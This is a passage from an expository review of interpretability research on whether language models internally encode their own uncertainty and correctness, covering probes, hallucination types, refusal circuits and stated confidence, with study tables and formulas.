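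The researchers argue that training matters more than size. They cite *instruction tuning*, which teaches a model to follow requests, and a method that adds an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and trains the model to use it. In their layer-by-layer averages, both kinds of training raised the probes' accuracy and moved the peak to an earlier layer. The best-layer figures support this only for Llama. Qwen's average barely changed after instruction tuning, and Mistral's fell by about 1.5 points after "I don't know" tuning. The case for training is therefore less settled than the paper's conclusion suggests.

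Two differences in method may explain why Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that P(True) and P(IK) improved with scale. Their largest model was 65 times the size of their smallest, a much wider range. They also retrained the whole model to produce P(IK), so a larger model could learn to make better use of the information it contained, while a linear probe finds only information that is already there in a simple form.

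P(True) also depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. Armstrong and colleagues found a clear effect of scale on the same kind of task, in which a model reads a proposed answer. Accuracy with the correctness direction rose from 61% in the smaller Qwen model to 80% in the larger one, and from 45% to 59% in the Llama models. There is therefore fairly good evidence that larger models are better at judging proposed answers, but weaker evidence that they contain a better signal of whether they themselves will succeed or fail.

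*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, which followed the classical Chinese model described earlier, also compares four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 English model with no post-training. Its internal measure is *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The researchers wrote 30 prompts about real historical events and 30 about invented ones, such as Napoleon winning at Waterloo, then divided the average perplexity of the invented group by that of the real group.

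| Model | Parameters | Real events | Invented events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 26.6 | 45.1 | 1.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 16.4 | 34.4 | 2.09 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 12.0 | 29.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 10.2 | 25.7 | 2.51 |

Larger models separated the two groups better, but they expressed no more doubt. The team sampled 30 replies to each of 10 questions that the models should be able to answer and 20 that they should not, and counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps". For GPT-2 XL, these phrases appeared in 2.7% of replies to the answerable questions and 4.7% of replies to the unanswerable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). GPT-2 XL completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

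The study used so few questions that it could have missed a modest increase in doubt. The two measurements also used different prompts, so we can't say that GPT-2 XL assigned a low probability to a particular question and still answered it confidently. And a prompt's perplexity measures how unexpected the text is, not how uncertain the model is about its answer. The growing ratio may only reflect the larger models' better knowledge of history. Even so, we have little reason to expect a base model to admit ignorance if its training texts rarely do.

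### A truth signal in a single layer

Training a very shallow network tests more directly whether depth is necessary. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on invented facts. Each training example consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and that subject's attribute. In ordinary words, an example might be "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct in a chosen share of the examples, and the researchers replaced both with random ones in the rest.

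In this arrangement, tracking whether an example is true helps the model predict the second attribute. If the first attribute is wrong, the second will be random too, so the model should not assign high probability to the correct one. With a very large number of possible attributes, the benefit of knowing whether an example is true equals the entropy of that yes-or-no question. This benefit is greatest when half the examples are true and very small when 99% are.

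Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a simplified version with fixed attention, in which the mechanism is easy to follow:

1. When the model reads "capital of France", the layer adds a component for the attribute it has memorised, "Paris", and subtracts one for the subject.
2. When it reads the attribute in the text, the layer does the reverse. It subtracts that attribute and adds the subject that the attribute belongs to.
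3. If the text has "Paris", the components largely cancel, leaving a short list of numbers (short in the geometric sense, close to zero). If the text has "Rome", they don't cancel. What remains is "Paris" minus "Rome", along with "capital of Italy" minus "capital of France".
4. A normalisation step then divides the activations by their length. After a true statement the length is small, so the division enlarges everything else in the activations, including the prediction of the second attribute. The model becomes more confident.

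The layer adds α₂ times the subject that fits the stated attribute and subtracts α₁ times the actual subject. It also adds β₁ times the memorised attribute and subtracts β₂ times the stated one. The squared length of the result is smaller for a true statement than for a false one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. The researchers proved that without the normalisation step, no linear probe on this simplified model's output at the first attribute could separate true examples from false ones.

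They then trained a fuller one-layer model, which had to learn its own attention, on data where 99% of examples were true. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and was predicting the correct second attribute even in false examples. Around batch 7,500, after about a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false, and the model began to lower its confidence after a false statement. This never happened when every training example was true.

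So a network can encode truth in this limited sense with few layers, but it needs memorised facts to compare the text with and training data in which falsehoods occur together. The mechanism compares a statement with memory, not with the world, so "true" here means whatever the training data most often paired with a subject. If the data had usually given Rome as the capital of France, the components would have cancelled for "Rome".

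The model also doesn't use the signal to correct errors. After one falsehood, it becomes less likely to state the next fact correctly, because a wrong completion is then the better prediction of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar tendency in Llama 3 8B. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct completion by a factor of about 4.5. When they shifted the activations along the direction from false to true statements, that probability tended to rise again, even after misleading sentences. This suggests that the full-sized model uses the direction too, although they present their toy mechanism as only one way such an encoding could arise.

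They made that change at layer 11, where their preliminary probes best separated true statements from false ones. That layer is only about a third of the way through the model, much shallower than any depth Armstrong and colleagues tested. The statements were all about which language somebody speaks, and the peak may come earlier for easy facts like these than for science questions. Either way, the result is another reason to doubt that the signal always appears at the same depth.

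### Changing the signal to see what the model does

Armstrong and colleagues interpret their results as a routing failure, in which the model holds information about correctness that does not reach its output. On TruthfulQA, choosing the answer with the most probable text was right 29% to 40% of the time, while using the correctness direction was right 72% to 81% of the time. But text probability is a weak baseline because it depends on wording as well as content. The direction was also derived using 50 questions with marked answers, so it may reflect how right answers on that test tend to sound. The gap therefore shows how much a researcher can decode with labels, not how much information about correctness failed to reach the model's output.

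Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing the activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes, as the Llama experiment did for truth. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this for doubt in *U-Space*, using directions they found without any marked answers. They started from published lists of words for uncertainty ("dubious", "unclear", "contradictory") and certainty ("undisputed", "conclusive"), which they sorted into four groups: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

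The difficulty is that words belong to the model's output, while the team wanted to read a middle layer. They bridged the gap with the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in one list changes when somebody slightly changes each number in another. Here it relates the activations h at layer ℓ and position t to those at the final layer L, at the same position or a later one (t′). Because the effect varies from text to text, the lens averages it over many ordinary passages:

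J = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The model has a list of weights w for each word, which turns the final activations into a score for that word. Multiplying w by the transpose of J gives the direction in the middle layer that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, now or later. An older technique, the logit lens, applies w directly to the middle layer's activations, as if the later layers left them unchanged.

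For each of the four groups, Braun and colleagues averaged the directions of the doubt words and subtracted the average for the certainty words. They made the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another and called the space they span the U-Space. To score a response, they take the activations two thirds of the way through the model's layers, at the point where its reasoning ends and its answer begins, and project them onto the four directions. They then multiply the result by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during the reasoning to get the final score.

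They tested the score on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, three models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks in general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and mathematics. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so they also made comparisons only among responses of similar length. The AUROCs below are averages over the three models.

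| Basis of the score | All responses | Similar length only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Reruns with slightly altered weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Doubt directions alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| Doubt directions and entropy combined | 0.711 | 0.692 |

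The combined score did best in both comparisons, but over all responses it led the altered-weights method by only 0.015, much less than the variation between models. For Magistral, simply counting tokens did better (0.678 against 0.657) until the team controlled for length. Other studies need this control too, because a method can appear to measure uncertainty when it mostly detects long answers. P(True), one of the estimates that improved with model size in 2022, did little better than chance in these much newer models.

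The directions pick up more than the doubt a model puts into words. Counting doubt words in the reasoning gave AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59 among responses of similar length. In Gemma, 77% of responses contained none of the listed words, and the combined score worked as well on those as on the full set. Across all layers, the directions worked best in the middle-to-late ones, roughly matching the trained probes.

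Finally, the team changed the activations by adding one of the directions at the layers around that depth:

new h = h + λ × (length of h) × direction

The number λ sets the strength of the push. Applying this push while a model read a question or reasoned about it made the model hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions.

This is stronger evidence than a successful probe that the model uses these directions, since the later layers respond to them. But Braun and colleagues built the directions from the model's tendency to produce words of doubt, so it isn't surprising that pushing along them produces doubtful text. The model also became doubtful about questions that were no harder than before. The experiment shows that these activations can make a model hesitate. Showing that a model normally relies on them to tell its right answers from its wrong ones would require another experiment,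 such as one that removed the directions and found that the model's hesitation no longer tracked its errors.

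## Errors a model makes consistently: why the internal signal misses them

The tracing experiments by Teplica and colleagues left out the questions on which a model was confidently wrong, which matter most to the hypothesis. When a model's answers scatter over many options, almost any measure of its uncertainty will be high. A *confident error* is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. To catch one without outside help, the model would need an internal signal that differs between true and false answers even when it produces both in the same way. Two recent experiments suggest that this signal is usually too weak.

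### Two kinds of hallucination

Researchers call a fluent but false answer a *hallucination*. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the word covers two different processes. In an *unassociated* hallucination, the answer depends little on anything the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The same model may produce an *associated* hallucination by saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and that city often appear together in its training text.

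Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors of two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as follows:

1. They took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.
2. Each model completed every prompt with its most probable tokens, and the team marked the answers against the database.
3. For each answer, they ran the model again with attention to the person's name blocked. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the text, so blocking it cuts the name off from the answer.
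4. They measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for correct answers, they called the error associated. Otherwise they called it unassociated.

Their measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities P before the block and Q after it, with M as the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

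where H is the entropy. The result is 0 bits if the block changes nothing and 1 bit if P and Q have no token in common.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of Llama's errors, but they were concentrated in answers about well-known people. The team divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. In the most-viewed group, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones. If a perfect detector removed every unassociated hallucination from the most-viewed group, about 21% of the remaining answers (14 of every 66) would still be wrong.

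### Shared recall and overlapping activations

Earlier research described how a model recalls a fact about a person. The early layers gather, at the position of the name, what the model has learned about the person. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the later layers select the attribute that the prompt asks for. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each of these stages, layer by layer. The disruptions that most affected correct answers also most affected associated hallucinations, while unassociated hallucinations changed much less.

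The activations showed the same pattern. At the position of the name, they were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated ones in layers 10 to 15 of Llama's 32. At the last token, the team compared activations from different prompts by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the early layers it was about 0.9 for every type of answer. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. The model's knowledge of each person seems to push the activations in a different direction. When the model has learned little about a person, the activations stay close to what the prompt's wording alone would produce.

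The team then measured how well the types separate into clusters, using the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when clusters overlap. For Llama, the coefficient was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated hallucinations.

Some of this follows from how the team sorted the errors. They labelled a hallucination as associated if blocking the name affected it strongly, so these hallucinations were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this for the attention results and treat the disruptions at the name and at the last token as independent checks. But the check at the name is not fully independent, because a change there can affect the answer only through attention. The detection scores are more informative because they measure how well a method can still tell correct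 answers from these hallucinations when both depend heavily on the name.

For those scores, the team trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one type, then tested it on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs for telling hallucinations from correct answers.

| Basis of the score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
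| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement in meaning among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The answer's probability is therefore useless for detecting associated hallucinations. The best probe does better, but at a middle threshold it caught only 60% of Llama's associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 8% of correct answers.

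The last row of the table covers methods that ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The best known is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues later did, and takes the entropy over the groups. If the question is where Obama was born, five samples that name five different cities have a semantic entropy of about 2.3 bits. Five that all give the correct answer, "Honolulu", have an entropy of 0, but so do five that all say "Chicago". Semantic entropy measures *output consistency*, which is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option, right or wrong. A high score can indicate a guess, but a confident error scores as low as a well-known fact.

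The first version of the paper, from October 2025, was titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* and claimed that internal states encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The current version says that they "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the scores better. Even the 0.69 may underestimate what the activations contain, because that probe read the last layer, and other studies have usually found the signal easiest to read in the middle layers or somewhat later. The study also tested only four kinds of facts, all about people.

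### What refusal training teaches

Developers often reduce hallucination by training a model to decline questions that it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues tested whether this works for both types of hallucination. They took 1,000 hallucinations of one type, replaced each false answer with a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama on these together with 1,000 correct answers. They then counted how often it refused new questions.

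After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type. It refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. So when an answer rested on learned associations, the model was no more likely to refuse if the answer was wrong. It seems to have learned to decline when it has little information about the person, rather than when it is about to be wrong.

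Training on associated hallucinations worked badly even for new examples of the same type. The model refused only 33% of them. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common pattern in associated hallucinations, whose activations depend on the person in question. Unassociated hallucinations have similar activations, so a model can learn one pattern that covers most of them.

### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

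Research on other models has found parts of a mechanism that could produce this behaviour. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how models recognise names. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of directions d plus a constant b:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

There are many thousands of directions, but nearly all the weights a are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each direction, often called a *feature*, corresponds to something a person can recognise.

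The team asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. Across all four categories, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off at around layer 9 in the smaller model.

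The team found these features in the base model, but the features also affect refusals in the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2B chat model refuse almost every time. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. This drop shows that the model normally uses the feature when it declines to answer, which is much of the evidence that was missing for the doubt directions in *U-Space*. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

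Strengthening the known-name feature sometimes made the model answer questions it had previously refused. For example, it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. On average, though, strengthening the feature reduced refusals only slightly.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial assistants. Their method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes, replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable component that approximates them, then follows how features in this replacement model influence one another. They found a circuit that works roughly like this:

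1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name leaves these features active, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Asked in one word which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball".

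The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features strongly enough. It had declined without intervention when asked the same question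 about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

In these cases the model's tendency to answer depended more on recognising the name than on knowing the fact. Teplica and colleagues had similarly found that restoring the word "Google" raised a probe's confidence without making the right answer more probable. Familiarity is often a useful guide, since a model usually knows more about famous people. But it is least useful for false associations, which also tend to concern famous people.

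The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku rests on a few worked examples, and the changes needed to alter the model's behaviour were large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation. Nobody has shown that this circuit produced the associated hallucinations in Llama and Mistral, which were base models with no training in refusal. The refusal results are what we would expect if fine-tuning had also taught those models to say "I don't know" when a subject is unfamiliar.

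### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

If a model's untrained signal mostly measures familiarity or recall, training might produce a better one. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy before answering, much as P(IK) does. They then examined what the trained models' predictions measured.

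The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine), and a set of arithmetic problems that the team generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in all.

With fixed options, the team could calculate accuracy and consistency exactly from the probabilities that a model gave to the letters. For each question,

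accuracy = p(correct option)

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log(M)

where M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Accuracy here is a probability for a single question, not the share of questions answered correctly. Consistency is 0 when the options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model puts 0.94 on a wrong option and 0.02 on each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.02. The entropy is

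H(p) = −0.94 log₂ 0.94 − 3 × 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.084 + 0.339 = 0.423 bits

The maximum entropy with four options is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so consistency is 1 − 0.423/2, or about 0.79. Moving the 0.94 probability to the correct option changes the accuracy to 0.94 but doesn't change the consistency.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 on the right option, 0.02 on each other | 0.94 | 0.79 |
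| 0.94 on a wrong option, 0.02 on each other | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence estimate that tracks consistency will give the first two rows the same score, although the second is a confident error. It will give the third row the lowest score, although the model is more likely to be right there than in the second. A model that searched for evidence only when this estimate was low would therefore not search on the second row's question, the one it is most likely to get wrong.

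The team added small adapters inside the network and a linear probe at its end to output the predicted accuracy. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. The adapted network could no longer answer questions, so the experiment produced a separate predictor for each model rather than a model that both answers and assesses itself.

The team used about 90% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. They split the questions by topic so that no category appeared in both sets, and they kept the models' average accuracy similar across the two.

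| Source | Examples of training topics | Test topics |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Biology, law, physics, psychology | Computer science, history, philosophy |
| MedMCQA | Anatomy, pharmacology, surgery | Ophthalmology, physiology, skin |
| Arithmetic | Easy addition, harder multiplication | Easy multiplication |

The arithmetic test was much closer to its training questions than the other two tests were to theirs. Training on easy addition and harder multiplication covers both the operation and the size of the numbers in the test, but nothing in pharmacology is as close to ophthalmology.

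Before training, the average correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test questions was 0.04, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After training, it was 0.73. But the untrained models stated a percentage in words, while the trained ones gave their estimate through the probe, so we can't attribute the rise to training alone. Yax and colleagues point out that an untrained probe would give arbitrary numbers, but a probe trained on the activations of the unmodified models would have been a closer baseline.

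### What the trained confidence tracked

On the medical test questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy, the points formed a U. Confidence was high where the model reliably chose the right option and on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was far lower.

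The pattern reversed on arithmetic with four options, where the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The difference held across the ten models. On average, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency for the academic and medical datasets, and 0.27 higher for arithmetic.

Training on similar problems, rather than anything about arithmetic itself, explains why some models tracked accuracy on arithmetic. The team tested this by evaluating each trained model on the test questions of all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. Those trained on medical or academic questions tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic.

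They also measured how far each test question was from the training data. An embedding model turned every question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the distance was the average to the 100 nearest training questions. For each question they calculated

Δe = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

which is negative when confidence is closer to accuracy and positive when it is closer to consistency. Over 38,581 test questions, Δe rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.49. That is a clear trend, but distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

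On every dataset, confidence correlated most strongly with consistency early in training. With further training on medical and academic questions, confidence came to track accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the test questions. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions, which didn't help with new topics. On arithmetic, confidence soon began to track accuracy on both the training and test questions, presumably because the problems are so alike.

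Because the probe read the end of the network, it might only have picked up the probabilities the model was about to output. The team therefore repeated the whole experiment with the probe halfway through the network's layers. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still tracked consistency about as strongly as before on medical and academic questions, but on arithmetic it no longer tracked accuracy much more closely than consistency. The network therefore already has information about how concentrated the answers will be by its halfway point, but tracking accuracy on familiar problems seems to depend more on later layers.

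Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person self-knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They call accuracy tracking third-person, since an outside observer could also learn from examples that a model is bad at multiplication. The same doubt arose about P(IK) in 2022. The first-person form transfers to new subjects, but it measures how settled an answer is, not whether it is true. They write, "A model has no direct access to the truth, only to its own beliefs". They add that people may be similar, citing a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which confidence in visual judgments followed people's self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

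These results leave open whether the trained confidence contains information about accuracy beyond consistency. Accuracy and consistency are related, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent, so comparing two correlations can't separate them. A more direct test would check whether confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones among equally consistent answers. The models were also fairly small and had no opportunity to reason.

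As models improve, more of their consistent answers are right, so consistency becomes a better predictor of success even if the models get no better at detecting their own mistakes. This could account for part of the improvement with model size that Kadavath and colleagues reported, though neither team tested it.

### Probes that do better than chance

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that probes detect some of these errors. The last-token probes scored 0.69 and 0.63 on associated hallucinations, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude 0.5 for both models. An older study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), also supports this reply. It argued that earlier researchers had underestimated the signal because they read it at the wrong token.

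In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The team trained linear probes on the activations at such answer tokens in base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia, mathematics, and WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

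| Basis of the score | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), read at the answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These scores combine all errors, including scattered guesses, which are easier to detect. To separate the types, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. They called a question "consistently incorrect" if the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples, and "many answers" if the samples contained more than ten different answers. They then trained probes to distinguish each type from all the others. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for "many answers" but only 0.59 to 0.67 for "consistently incorrect". Scattered answers are therefore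 much easier to detect from the activations than a repeated mistake, though the second range doesn't measure how well a probe tells right answers from wrong ones, since the other types included both.

The team's best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from another test, in which the probe chose from the 30 samples the answer it rated most likely to be correct. On some groups of questions, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The groups with substantial gains included questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but produced the right one at least once. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still generate another.

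Some of the gain on those questions is expected, because the model's usual answer is wrong and any method that sometimes chooses differently could do better. But a probe that had learned only to measure consistency wouldn't tend to pick the rarer, correct answer, so the result is good evidence that activations at the answer contain some information about truth that the model's choice of answer doesn't reflect. Choosing among samples still can't help when the right answer never appears, which is the most persistent kind of confident error.

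That information transfers poorly to other kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but none could be lower, because the scoring rule counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6 in case a signal had reversed. The probes rarely scored higher than the best method based on output probabilities. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as trivia questions and questions about film roles.

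Probes can therefore catch some confident errors, but only after training on answers to similar questions, marked right or wrong. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, the model's confidence tracked its accuracy only on questions close to those for which training had supplied its true accuracy. In both cases, the information that distinguished confident errors from facts originally came from an answer key outside the model.

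## What a model's stated confidence reports

A model's *stated confidence* is the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. People who use a chatbot can ask for this, even though they can't train probes on its activations and often can't see its token probabilities. The third step of the hypothesis requires the reply to reflect the model's internal uncertainty signal. But a model could also give a plausible reply without drawing on that signal, since its training text contains many people saying how sure they are.

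### When a model works out its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two explanations of how a model arrives at its stated confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it might assess each answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later. They mostly studied Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models.

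Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A transformer's computation at each position can draw only on earlier text. At the line break, the model has not yet read that anyone wants a rating, so an assessment at that point must be automatic. The team looked for one by changing the activations:

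1. They pushed the activations along a direction that separates high from low confidence. At the line break, this changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 of 62, and at the final colon in layers 30 to 35. One token after the line break, it had no effect.
2. They replaced the answer with average activations, and the stated confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
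3. They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it.

The team also blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of runs, no more than in a control. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed it in about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment, though the information may also take other routes, since the digit stayed the same in most runs. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break made no difference. The team thinks the information then travelled through the hundred or more tokens between the line break and the colon.

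This assessment contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model selects its first token, did not affect stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates a finished answer separately from producing it. Teplica and colleagues had found little sign of a separate mechanism, but they studied a trained probe's estimate rather than the confidence a model states after answering.

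The additional information did not make stated confidence better at detecting errors. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

### An experiment on committing and abstaining

A later experiment suggests what the additional information might be. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapted a test from research on animals. In the original, a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. How long it is willing to wait indicates how confident it is. The version for language models has three steps:

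1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right. It uses either ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100.
3. In another prompt, it sees the question and answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user, who is fictitious, or to abstain.

The first two prompts don't mention the third step, and the third prompt doesn't include the rating. So if the rating predicts the decision, that can't be because the model read its own rating and acted on it.

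Kumaran compared stated confidence with *token-probability confidence*, here the probability the model gave to its chosen option. He first raised the temperature until this probability was well calibrated on a separate set of questions. He needed temperatures from 3.4 to 7.8, so the original probabilities were far too extreme.

For each measure of confidence he then calculated the *decision–truth gap*:

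gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first AUROC is the chance that an answer the model gives to the user has higher confidence than one it withholds. The second, which is the usual measure, is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model gives an answer than of whether the answer is right.

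The table gives the gaps for four models that answered without reasoning first. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions, which Kumaran made multiple-choice with four options each. The MMLU-Pro questions were on scientific and technical subjects and had ten options each.

| Questions | Model | Stated, ten classes | Stated, 0 to 100 | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
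| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
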